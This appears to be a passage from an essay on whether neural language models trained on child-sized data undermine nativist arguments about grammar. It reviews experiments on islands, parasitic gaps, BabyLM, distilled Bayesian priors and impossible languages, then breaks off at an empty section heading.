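The model with the strong tree bias failed on islands even though it had more help than an innate preference for trees would give a child. It had a grammatical analysis of every training sentence, whereas a child has to work out each structure herself. The failure fits the earlier point about Selim's car, that trees can represent forbidden questions as easily as permitted ones. Nativists could take the failure as a sign that children need a more specific constraint. But Yang and colleagues tried only one version of each bias, at one corpus size, and they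 suggest that children may need several biases working together.

### Gaps that depend on other gaps

Lan and colleagues used a harder test in their reply to Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy, who had argued that language models learn how English question words work, including islands, and that this undermines the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in this area.

A question word normally leaves a gap later in the sentence. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the gap comes after "with", where a person's name would otherwise go. "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday" is ungrammatical because "Mary" fills the gap. All seven models that Lan and colleagues tested handled this example correctly.

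Some gaps are allowed only if there is another one. The restriction that rules out "What will Selim sell his car and?" doesn't apply when both halves of a pair have a gap, as in "What will Selim buy today and sell tomorrow?" Linguists call this across-the-board movement. Lan and colleagues tested it with pairs like these:

- "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon." (grammatical)
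- "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon." (ungrammatical)

They also tested parasitic gaps, where a gap in one part of the sentence is acceptable only because of another gap later on:

- "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon." (grammatical)
- "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon." (ungrammatical)

The first of these means that John's talking to someone will annoy that person. A model was right if it gave "soon" a higher probability than "you" after "annoy". Lan and colleagues generated thousands of such pairs with different words. GPT-3 was right on 72% of the across-the-board pairs and 41% of the parasitic gaps. None of the smaller models tested did better than 30% on the first or 18% on the second, so they usually favoured the ungrammatical sentence.

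This could just mean that "annoy you" is a very common phrase. Lan and colleagues therefore also measured whether the word "who" made a difference. They replaced it with "that" and filled the first gap with a name, as in "I know that John met Bob recently and is going to annoy…", so that "you" became correct and "soon" incorrect. If D is how strongly a model favours "soon" over "you", it passes when

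D(who) > D(that)

A model can pass this test even if it always gives "you" a higher probability, as long as "who" shifts the probabilities in the right direction. GPT-3 and another very large model, GPT-J, did well. But a transformer trained on Wikipedia text equivalent to about eight years of listening passed only 57% of across-the-board items and 14% of parasitic-gap items.

Lan and colleagues then tested whether the text or the learner was responsible for the failure. They added just 200 simple sentences to the Wikipedia text and trained the transformer again. On the easier measure, its score rose from 57% to 97% on across-the-board movement and from 14% to 66% on parasitic gaps. The network could evidently use such evidence when it was available, which suggests that the original text was too poor, as nativists claim. But the original text may have contained subtler evidence that a better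 learner would have used, as Misra and Mahowald's models used "a few days". Lan and colleagues accept this and call their conclusion tentative. They also trained only one network on the enriched text.

Lan and colleagues' argument has two further limits. They relied on the judgments of adults, who have heard far more than 50 million words. The result would be stronger evidence about children if five-year-olds shared those judgments. They also deliberately set aside whether any innate help with these sentences is specific to language.

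Language models do better on the basic restriction. English speakers accept some questions that seem to break it, as in "I know what she looked down and saw", and find others much worse. According to *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), modern language models show similar degrees of acceptability, which vary with word choice much as people's judgments do. That makes it less likely that only a dedicated grammar system could produce such judgments, but it doesn't show whether a learner could learn to make them from only as many words as a child hears.

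### Four years of BabyLM

One team's models might fail because of poor design, but many teams have worked on the problem through BabyLM since 2023. BabyLM sets two main limits on training text, 10 million and 100 million words, and lets teams redesign nearly everything else. Its main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. BLiMP covers far more of English grammar than POSH-Bench, but most of its material is easier. People score roughly 90% on BLiMP individually and 96% by majority vote.

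Bazin and colleagues compared the results up to 2025. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, did best, scoring 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. It learned partly by filling in missing words using the words on both sides, whereas a child has to interpret speech as it arrives. Of the models they compared that only predicted the next word, the best scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

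Since 2025, BabyLM has allowed at most ten passes through the text, and scores have been lower. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that the official starting models for the 10-million-word contest in 2026 scored 65% and 72%. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that ten of the leading entries scored between 67% and 73% in September 2026. The entry with the highest overall score came from an AI research system that designed and ran its own experiments, but it led the best entry from another team by less than half a point. With 100 million words, the best BLiMP score in May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The organisers rewrote the testing software in 2025, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but they do show that the gap hasn't closed under the stricter rules.

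BabyLM has also tested some of the middle view's ideas about timing and feedback. Many teams have tried giving models simple sentences first, but Bazin and colleagues report that sorting the text by hand hasn't consistently helped. This is some evidence against the idea that children learn better by starting small, although sorting text is a different mechanism from a maturing memory. In 2025, a new contest let small models learn from the reactions of larger ones. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that this was still less effective than training on ordinary text. In the winning entry, though, a large model graded stories for readability, coherence and creativity, which is very different feedback from a parent's puzzled look.

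The best approaches changed the network's design or what it had to predict. This broadly supports the view that general learning machinery can improve, because none of the winners needed a built-in rule of English. But the models may be learning differently from children. One sign is that they learn words in a different order. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) found no reliable match between the order in which a strong entry from that year learned words and the order in which children learn them. The standard model used for comparison tended to learn words in the opposite order to children.

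Another sign is that the kind of text the models are trained on hardly matters. Models trained on conversations with children and models trained on Wikipedia have reached the same BLiMP score from the same small number of words. Bazin and colleagues infer that the models and children learn by different computations, but children also seem to manage with very different kinds of input, which weakens the inference. The Tseltal children mentioned earlier, for example, heard little speech addressed to them and still reached the usual milestones.

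### What would settle it

The experiments so far show that a learner with no built-in grammar can learn some grammar from a child's share of words. Bazin and colleagues are right that these results neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor prove that children have Universal Grammar. The models need far more language than children do to reach the same level, and on some of the nativists' favourite examples they have made almost no progress.

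Lan and colleagues describe an ideal experiment, which would take a powerful learner with no bias towards the rule in question, train it on linguistic input like a child's, and examine directly what it had learned. They suggest using a system that searches for a short computer program that accepts the right sentences, since a general programming language can express the rules of grammar without favouring them. Such systems can currently handle only very small amounts of text. Neural networks can handle enough text, but whether they are unbiased is disputed.

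A success would settle more than a failure. If a general learner made one pass through 10 to 50 million words recorded around a single child, with the revealing sentences removed, and then matched five-year-olds on questions, islands, binding and *wanna*, that would show children don't need innate grammar to learn those rules. Nativists would lose some of their best examples, though they could look for others. The result would be even more convincing if the learner also made the mistakes children make along the way and avoided those children never make.

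If the learner failed, someone could always build a better one, so the most useful experiment would then compare remedies. If a bias that serves only grammar closed the gap, and a wide range of general biases of similar strength did not, nativists would have their strongest evidence yet. If practice with nested brackets, a maturing memory or a prior distilled from other data closed it instead, the innate help would look general. The POSH-Bench experiment was a small version of this comparison, and none of the three biases it tested closed the gap.

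## How large the missing prior is and what could supply it

Any remedy has to be strong enough to close the gap between models and children, and Bayes' rule lets us measure that strength in bits. If a learner initially considers one grammatical rule half as probable as another, that rule starts one bit behind. It gains one bit each time the learner hears a sentence that is twice as probable under that rule as under the other. The question of how much grammar is innate then becomes how many bits of help a child needs at the start, given what she will hear.

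### Learning with unlimited time

A language whose only word is "ha" can illustrate Gold's theorem. Its longest sentence might have any number of "ha"s, or there might be no longest sentence. A child who always assumes that the longest sentence she has heard is the limit will never settle on an answer if the language has no limit. If she decides at some point that there is no limit, she may be wrong, and no correct sentence can show her that. E. Mark Gold proved that any learner has the same problem if its candidates include every finite language and at least one infinite one.

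Gold's result looks devastating because he gives the learner unlimited time, memory and examples. But he also requires her to settle eventually on exactly the right language, whichever candidate it is and whatever order the sentences arrive in, even one designed to mislead her. She can learn nothing from how often a sentence occurs. Gold suggested that children might consider fewer languages, receive corrections that nobody had noticed, or hear sentences only in certain orders. Nativists took up the first suggestion.

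Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi replied in 2007 with a learner who does use frequencies and prefers simple explanations. She considers every computer program that could produce what she hears, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its prior probability. If she hears a million sentences and none has more than three "ha"s, she will conclude that three is the limit, because a language without a limit would probably have produced a longer sentence by then. Chater and Vitányi assume only that some computable process, possibly involving chance, generates the speech.

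Their argument builds on a theorem by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose someone encodes the speech as 0s and 1s, and the learner's error at each step is the difference between the probability she gives to a 1 and the true probability. Then

expected sum of squared errors ≤ K × (ln 2) / 2

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the language with the right frequencies. If K is 10,000, the expected total never exceeds about 3,500, however long she listens, so her errors must almost die out.

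Neither result establishes what a brain needs. Gold's learner faces a harder task than any child does, and no computer could carry out Chater and Vitányi's procedure, which compares infinitely many programs. K also depends on the programming language. Switching programming languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two, which a learner with endless text can ignore. For a child with a few million sentences, a few thousand bits could determine whether learning succeeds. Universal Grammar as Katzir defines it, which is partly a programming language, could fit within those few thousand bits.

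### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a child is choosing between the two rules for forming questions, moving the first "is" or moving the "is" of the main clause. The second rule is correct but takes 20 more bits to write down in whatever code her brain uses, so she starts out thinking it 2²⁰ (about a million) times less probable. Most questions fit both rules, but "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" is eight times as probable under the correct rule, because under the wrong rule it has to be an exception or a mistake. Each question like this therefore adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits of evidence for the correct rule. After six of them, the correct rule is still two bits behind. After the seventh, it is one bit ahead, which makes it twice as probable as the other rule.

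How many words she must hear depends on how rare such sentences are:

words needed = telling sentences needed × words per sentence ÷ share of sentences that are telling

At five words to a sentence, the averages come out as follows.

| Penalty on the correct rule | Telling sentences needed | If 1 sentence in 1,000 is telling | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 7 | 35,000 words | 3.5 million | 35 million |
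| 8 bits | 3 | 15,000 words | 1.5 million | 15 million |
| 2 bits | 1 | 5,000 words | 500,000 | 5 million |

If one sentence in a million is evidence for the correct rule, a child who has heard ten million words has heard about two such sentences, which together provide 6 bits of evidence. To choose that rule, she needs a prior that penalises it by less than 6 bits instead of 20, so the missing prior must supply a little over 14 bits.

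The numbers are very different for Chomsky's own example. If telling questions make up 0.1% of what a child hears, she will hear seven within about a week, and the 2,000 in her first ten million words will provide 6,000 bits of evidence. Yet the transformers in the POSH-Bench study did little better than chance on questions, even when their training text included such sentences and so, by this measure, gave them plenty of evidence. Perhaps training never brought them near the correct rule, or perhaps a telling sentence gives a network much less evidence than it gives a learner who is already considering both rules. A toddler may have the same difficulty. If so, a useful innate bias would have to make her consider the correct rule, because reducing the penalty on a rule she never considers would not help.

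For other rules, the child hears no sentence that clearly favours the stricter version over a looser one. Hardly anyone says "What will Selim sell his car and?", so the only evidence against a rule that allows such questions is their absence. Suppose the looser rule predicts one in every 100,000 sentences. Each sentence of any other kind then favours the stricter rule by about 0.000014 bits, which would offset a 20-bit penalty on the stricter rule after 1.4 million sentences, or 7 million words. If the looser rule predicts only one such question in a million sentences, it would take about 70 million words, more than a five-year-old has heard. Whether the absence of these questions is enough evidence therefore depends on how often people have reason to ask about one of two things joined by "and", which someone would have to count.

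### How much an adult knows

Another measure is the number of bits a whole language takes up. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) give a best guess of about 12.5 million bits for what an adult English speaker has learned. They treat learning as a reduction in uncertainty, so someone who has narrowed eight equally likely possibilities down to one has learned 3 bits.

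| Part of language | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
| The sounds of words | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 12,000,000 | 554,000 to 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Syntax | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |

Word meanings dominate because there are so many words. Mollica and Piantadosi assume that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that placing each in a space of possible meanings takes about 300 bits, or 300 yes-or-no answers. The low end of the range comes from the extreme nativist assumption that people are born with all 40,000 meanings and only have to match them with words, which would still take more than half a million bits.

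For syntax, they took 111 textbook sentences chosen to illustrate different constructions and counted the ways to group each sentence's words into nested pairs. A three-word sentence has two groupings, so knowing the right one is worth 1 bit. In "Bill met John", the last two words go together, while in "Jill's sister cried", the first two do. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 groupings, so knowing the right one is worth about 14 bits. The 111 sentences total 697 bits, or about one bit every two or three days for the first five years of life.

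On this count, innate knowledge of syntax could save a child at most 697 bits. But the count covers only how words group together. It omits the rules nativists care about most, which determine whom "herself" can refer to and which questions are ungrammatical. Mollica and Piantadosi also leave out intonation, the conventions of conversation and the knowledge of which words tend to follow which, because nobody knows how to measure these well.

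A small amount of information can still be hard to find. A random password of about a hundred characters also holds about 700 bits, and nobody could guess it. Mollica and Piantadosi similarly note that 697 bits are enough to pick out one system among roughly 10²¹⁰. They nevertheless suggest that any innate knowledge specific to language would most likely help with word meanings, where children have the most to learn. That doesn't follow from the totals alone, because the prior has to supply only what the evidence doesn't. The evidence may cover most of the 12 million bits, since a child hears common words thousands of times, often with the thing they name in front of her.

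### Putting a prior into a network

Researchers can also install a prior in a learner and measure how much less data it needs. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025, first released in 2023) starts from a program that Yuan Yang and Piantadosi described in *One model for the learning of language*. The program, a practical relative of Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner, searches for a short set of rules that fits a few examples. From the strings *a*, *aa* and *aaa*, it infers that any number of *a*s is allowed, since that rule is shorter than the list. But it takes between a minute and seven days to learn one toy language, and it can't handle anything close to millions of English sentences. Neural networks can handle that much text but usually need many examples, so McCoy and Griffiths tried to transfer a prior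 of the same kind into a network, in four steps.

1. **Define the prior.** They chose a few basic operations for building artificial languages, such as joining strings, choosing between them and repeating them. One language consists of an A, then one or more Cs, then either F or B, which gives ACF, ACCB and so on. Repetition can also nest, turning AB into AABB and AAABBB. A further operation, synchrony, keeps separate parts of a string in step. Languages that take fewer operations to describe get a higher prior probability.
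2. **Sample languages.** They drew 25,000 languages at random from this prior, so simple ones came up most often.
3. **Learn good starting weights.** For each language, they copied an LSTM, trained the copy on some strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original so that a fresh copy would have learned that language better. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn.
4. **Train on English.** They replaced the parts of the network that handle individual words with random ones, because English has far more words than the artificial languages, and trained it on about 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children.

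The third step can be written as

M′ᵢ = the result of training Mᵢ on language i

Mᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢ − γ ∇L(M′ᵢ)

where M stands for the starting weights, L is the trained copy's error on new strings and γ sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which changing the *starting* weights would most increase the *trained* copy's error, and the adjustment goes the other way.

An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as Yang and Piantadosi's program to do equally well on 56 artificial languages new to the network. The LSTM with the installed prior nearly matched the program and took at most five minutes per language. In the worked example, needing a tenth as many examples would be roughly like cutting the penalty on the correct rule from 20 bits to 2.

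The prior helped much less with English. McCoy and Griffiths measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word. With all the training text, the prior lowered perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.66, or less than a hundredth of a bit per word. It helped more when data were scarce, as a prior should. In the earlier version, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reported that with about 270,000 words of training text, the prior lowered a small network's perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2, or about a sixth of a bit per word.

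The networks also judged pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in four sets of tests. The prior raised accuracy by about one percentage point on three sets and a third of a point on the fourth. Much of the gain on two of the sets came from sentences with repeated structures, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without those sentences, the prior made no reliable difference on one set. The prior therefore helped with English mainly where English resembles the artificial languages, and the results don't suggest that it would solve the nativists' hard cases in general.

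### A prior or a useful mechanism

Researchers have since disputed what the network learned. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, built 5,000 artificial languages of varying complexity and repeated the meta-learning with different mixtures of them. If meta-learning installs a preference for simplicity, training mostly on complicated languages should have made the network worse, but it made no clear difference. Training on a single language could help as much as training on all 5,000, provided that the language required something like counting, such as one in which every string has equal numbers of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s. Training on languages that need only a simple memory helped little.

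Goodale and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a reusable mechanism, probably a counter. They tried GRUs, a related type of network that can't easily develop counters, and found no benefit from the practice. This fits their explanation well, though they didn't look for a counter inside the LSTMs, and they tested only artificial languages.

McCoy and Griffiths tested their explanation by leaving out one operation at a time. Networks that had never practised on recursive languages were slower to learn new ones that required recursion. That could be because they lacked the right prior or because they had never developed the right mechanism.

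In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Katzir, object that good starting weights aren't a prior, because a prior penalizes complicated hypotheses throughout learning, whereas starting weights affect only where learning begins. McCoy and Griffiths had trained their networks on each artificial language's examples for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained one of the networks for longer, it fitted those examples more and more closely but predicted new strings less accurately.

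They also found that the original test had been lenient, because it considered only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, each string is some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. After 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 of each letter, the network had a perfect score. But it could predict where a string should end only up to 38 of each letter, and 100,000 examples raised that limit only to 45. Yang and Piantadosi's program had found the actual rule, which holds for any number of letters.

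The objection is convincing as a point about priors. It matters less for a theory of how children learn language, since 38 is well beyond the longest training example and adults already struggle with a sentence that has three nested clauses. The tenfold saving on common patterns also remains, whatever produces it. But that saving depended on researchers stopping the training at a good moment, and a theory of how children learn would have to explain what plays that role in the brain.

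A more direct approach would make the length of the hypothesis part of what training minimises. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the usual substitute, keeping the weights small, isn't enough because the decimal places of one small weight could encode an entire text. The drawback is that measures of length usually don't change smoothly with the weights, and the standard way of training large networks relies on smooth changes.

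Large transformers can also benefit from practice on artificial languages. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with a billion weights on strings of matched brackets whose pairs could cross, as in "([{])}". The model then needed a third less training, counting the practice, to reach a given level of performance on English text. In smaller models, the parts that mattered most for brackets were also especially important for English, which supports the idea of reusable mechanisms. Practice on strings that repeated themselves made English harder to learn. But even with the saving, the large model needed 1.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), many times what a child hears. In the POSH-Bench experiment, practice with brackets gave only small and uneven gains.

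### Whether such a prior is specific to language

*Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, another comment on the work, calls the installed prior "something akin to a Universal Grammar" and disputes that the simulations support rapid learning of English. The comparison is reasonable if Universal Grammar means any prior over languages, but the strict definition requires a prior that serves only language. Joining, choosing and repeating are also useful for planning a route or playing a tune, and programmers use nearly the same operations to search files for phone numbers. Synchrony comes closest to being specialised for language, because McCoy and Griffiths adapted it from a type of grammar, though keeping two sequences in step is also useful in dancing.

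The method also works outside language. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, used it to install a preference for short logical definitions, such as "green or triangle". They then gave the network a task from an old psychology experiment, in which people saw nine objects sorted into two categories and had to classify all 16 possible objects. The network's answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers, while an ordinary network gave every object the same probability. This shows that people's preference for short descriptions extends beyond grammar. But Marinescu and colleagues installed different operations from those used for language, so they haven't shown that one prior can work for both language and concept learning.

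A fairer test would install a single prior and measure how much data it saves on grammar, music and planning. If it helped equally with all three, there would be little reason to call it Universal Grammar. McCoy and Griffiths propose a related experiment in the 2023 version of their paper. It would install general biases in some networks and language-specific ones in others, train them all on what children hear, and see which learn most like people.

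The answer would leave open how a brain comes to have the prior. McCoy and Griffiths store their prior in a network's starting weights, but don't claim that people store it that way. Elman and colleagues consider this form of innateness the least plausible for the cortex. Genes might instead specify an architecture in which the right mechanisms develop easily, as counters do in LSTMs but not in GRUs. A child might also develop such mechanisms through earlier experience with things other than grammar. The designer of a brain-like AGI could use any of these methods, for example by copying starting weights from another network or giving the system suitable exercises before it hears its first sentence.

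## Whether language models are evidence about a general cortical learner

Even if a language model learned all of a five-year-old's grammar from only as many words as a five-year-old has heard, a child's cortex might not learn grammar the same way. Concluding that it does requires assuming that language models are general learners and that the cortex resembles them in the ways that matter, and critics doubt both assumptions.

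### Designs that engineers selected

A learner with no biases could only repeat its training data, since any set of sentences fits endlessly many languages. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, add that language models aren't even typical learners, the kind someone might choose without language in mind. These models have been optimised twice. Training adjusts a model's connections to fit its text, but before that, engineers chose its design by trying out many models, millions by Chemla and Nefdt's estimate, and keeping and modifying those that did best on tests. Chemla and Nefdt compare this earlier process to natural selection.

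A transformer's success with grammar may therefore partly reflect biases that engineers selected without knowing what they were. Tests that expose a model's failures can also guide this selection. When Lan and colleagues showed that models did badly on parasitic gaps, they gave engineers a new target, so a later model's success there would be weaker evidence about what can be learned from text alone. Chemla and Nefdt think a fair test would be to draw learners at random from those with no bias towards language and see whether they learn it as people do, but they know of nobody who has tried this.

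Picking the best of a million model designs in one round supplies at most about 20 bits of prior information, though many rounds could supply far more. But engineers mostly selected models for how well they did after reading enormous amounts of text, so few of those bits need concern the rules that children learn from much less language. Selection has evidently not supplied the missing prior for Chomsky's yes/no questions, because small transformers trained on about as many words as a child hears do little better than chance on them.

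Transformers also work well on images and sound, which suggests that much of what engineers selected is general. Chemla and Nefdt reply that a large network could contain one subnetwork for language and another for pictures, plus a switch that sends each input to the right one. But the network would have developed that division during training, much as people who learn to read develop a patch of cortex for written words, so the division would not be evidence of a built-in language system.

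The argument doesn't show that children have innate grammar, either. If anything, it shows that trial and error can produce a good language learner without anyone writing down rules of grammar. Evolution could have shaped the cortex's architecture in the same way.

### Which designs prefer structure

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) measured how much a network's design affects the rules it learns. They trained small networks to turn statements into questions in a toy English of 75 words. Every question in the training data fitted both the rule of moving the first auxiliary verb and the rule of moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. The two rules gave different questions for the test sentences. For example, "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" should become a question starting with "Do", but a network that moves the first auxiliary will start it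 with "Don't".

Design details with no obvious connection to grammar greatly affected how often the networks followed the structural rule. A GRU followed it on 78% of test sentences with one kind of attention and 17% with another. An LSTM's rate rose from 5% to 43% when the researchers limited the size of the numbers it could store. They suspect that this limit makes it harder for the network to count words, and therefore to identify which auxiliary comes first.

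None of these networks consistently followed structural rules across tasks, though. A second task was to put sentences like "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The structural answer is "swims", which agrees with "zebra", but they nearly always produced "swim", which agrees with the nearest noun. Only a network that processed each sentence along the branches of its correct grammatical tree did well on both tasks. The percentages below show how often a typical network of each kind followed the structural rule.

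| Network | Questions | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRU | 1% | 4% |
| Ordinary GRU, with brackets marking the phrases | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped GRU, with trees that always branch to the right | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-shaped GRU, with the correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The tree-shaped network could still learn the wrong rules from examples that clearly supported them, so the trees biased what it learned but did not strictly limit it. McCoy and colleagues conclude that children probably have biases about which trees to build. They add that a child might work out the trees from the melody of speech or from meaning, without innate knowledge of their structure.

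They didn't test transformers, and later work has weakened their conclusion. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes experiments in which Ahuja and colleagues trained language models on English-like text where every verb stood next to its subject. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to "The key to the cabinets are on the table". Futrell and Mahowald's reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), reports that Ahuja and colleagues also got models to learn the structural rule for questions from ambiguous examples by giving them a more realistic training task. So a learner can learn to prefer structural rules without built-in syntax trees. But if changing the training task can reverse the result, results from a single network can't establish what general learners do as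 a class.

### Languages that nobody speaks

We can also learn what biases a model has by testing which languages are hard for it to learn. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If that is true, the models lack whatever makes human languages the way they are.

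Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by training GPT-2's design from scratch on English and on altered versions of the same text. The table illustrates the main alterations with the sentence "They clean their very messy kitchen every single day". (The experiments rearranged tokens, which are sometimes only pieces of words.)

| Alteration | Result | Difficulty for GPT-2 |
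|---|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | No consistent order | Hardest |
| One arbitrary order for each length of sentence | "single They kitchen day clean very every their messy" | Next hardest |
| The same reordering of every three words | "their They clean kitchen very messy day every single" | Much easier, but harder than English |
| Odd-numbered words first, then even-numbered | "They their messy every day clean very kitchen single" | Much easier, but harder than English |
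| Reversal after a marker, R | "They clean their R day single every kitchen messy very" | Slightly harder than English with the same marker |
| A plural marker, P, four words after the verb | "They clean their very messy kitchen P every single day" | Barely harder than with P right after the verb |

In every group, GPT-2 learned English, or the version closest to it, most easily. It could learn to put the plural marker four words after the verb, but it predicted the marker better when the marker came directly after the verb. Kallini and colleagues think this reflects a bias towards information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. Such a bias could be just as useful for predicting a tune or tomorrow's weather, so it wouldn't count as innate grammar.

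In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object that the hardest languages in the comparison would be harder than English for any learner. A random word order contains no pattern to learn, and a different order for each sentence length amounts to learning many languages at once. The languages with one simple but unnatural rule were almost as easy as English for the models. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the experiments with Kallini, reply that every altered language was harder than English. Both statements are correct, but small differences are a weak basis for explaining why no human language counts words to place its plural markers.

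Experiments in more languages have given mixed results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on matching texts in 12 languages, each with about as much content as 10 million words of English. In 11 of them, the real language was easier for GPT-2 than all its scrambled versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, which was about as easy with each pair of neighbouring tokens swapped. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English scrambled in groups of three. GPT-2's difficulty with a language therefore doesn't show whether people could speak it.

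Yang and colleagues also tried less bizarre languages, which keep phrases intact but order the words inside them in ways no known language does, as in "blue three those cars". Their models predicted text in these languages no worse than in languages with attested word orders. But the models generalised better in the attested languages, which suggests a bias like people's, but weaker.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found even less sign that GPT-2 prefers natural languages. They applied six alterations to nine languages, and the real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Reversing the whole sentence made seven of the nine languages slightly easier, as did swapping the first and third words. But most of the differences were tiny, and counting wins gives a tiny difference as much weight as a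 large one. The result is therefore better evidence that GPT-2 often has no preference than that it prefers unnatural languages. Ziv and colleagues also divided text into tokens differently and used different training settings, and they admit that these choices could have changed the results. They argue that a bias this fragile can't explain a pattern found in nearly every human language.

These alterations are also far from the patterns that linguists usually study. Katzir's imaginary word "gleeb" would make a better test because a language containing it would otherwise look normal.

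### Models with and without human limits

All these experiments assume that people couldn't learn the altered languages, but the evidence for that is thin. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught adults real and invented rules of Italian, some of which depended on counting words. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the adults learned the unnatural version about as quickly and accurately as the real one. But brain scans showed more activity for the real rules in part of Broca's area, a frontal region associated with syntax. In an earlier study that Chemla and Nefdt describe, neither a man with an exceptional gift for languages nor a control group could learn rules that ignored sentence structure. Neither study shows what a child could learn from birth, and it would be unethical to raise a child on an impossible language to find out.

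Language models are hard to use as evidence about children, because nativists can defend innate grammar whichever languages the models learn. If a model struggles with the same languages as people do, it has a bias, and nativists can say that children are born with a similar one and that engineers selected it in the model. If a model learns every language equally well, it lacks something that people seem to have, and nativists can say that it doesn't learn as people do.

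To resolve this, we need to identify the bias. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose refining models until they better separate possible from impossible languages, then studying which biases made the difference. If those biases also helped with music or planning, they would be consistent with a general learner, even if the model's limits on learning language closely matched ours.

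A human-like learner also doesn't have to find unnatural languages impossible. Byrnes thinks the cortex can learn quantum mechanics, which is stranger than a reversed sentence. Impossible languages might be absent because they are awkward to use, or because the effects of weak biases against them accumulate over generations of speakers. This explanation is incomplete until someone identifies those biases. But it means a language model's ability to learn an impossible language doesn't rule it out as a rough model of the cortex.

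### How a transformer differs from the cortex

Even a perfectly general language model might learn very differently from a brain. Transformers learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and then adjusts all the connections slightly. Neuroscientists don't know whether the brain does anything equivalent. If it doesn't, a model's success may depend on a method that children lack. But if the brain learns more from each example, a model's failure on 50 million words is weak evidence that a child's cortex would fail too. GPT-2 can also look back at an exact record of up to 1,024 tokens, while people soon forget the exact wording of what they hear, so its success with long sentences is slightly less impressive.

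Learning only from text is mostly a handicap, since text leaves out cues such as the pauses that often mark where phrases begin and end. McCoy and colleagues accept that a general learner might succeed with such cues where their networks failed. But text makes words easier to identify, because writers have already separated them and spelled each one the same way every time.

The models in these experiments also have no drives and nothing like Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. They don't need one because researchers in effect do part of the brainstem's job by choosing the models' text and training them only to predict the next word. A model's success would therefore show at most what a cortex could learn once something had made it attend to speech.

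The models also learn without talking to anyone, whereas feedback from listeners may help children learn some rules. This is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a model's failures. Companies train chatbots on people's reactions, but only after the models have learned from far more words than any child could hear.

Most of these differences make a model's failures less informative than its successes. If a model learned language from about as many words as a child hears, that would count against nativists even if the model barely resembled a brain. For Byrnes, it would show only that the kind of learning he attributes to the cortex is possible.

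In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) call this reasoning the Proxy View. The model stands in for a theory of the human mind that has less built-in grammar than Chomsky's and that researchers can't test directly. They complain that supporters rarely say what that theory is. A cortex that learns from scratch is an obvious candidate, but nobody has described its learning algorithm precisely enough to tell whether a transformer is a good proxy for it.

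Models also seem to generalise differently from people, even when they give the same answers. Chemla and Nefdt describe nonsense strings that get a model to name a country's capital more reliably than a plain English prompt does. People who learn English don't also learn to respond to such strings.

### Futrell and Mahowald and their critics

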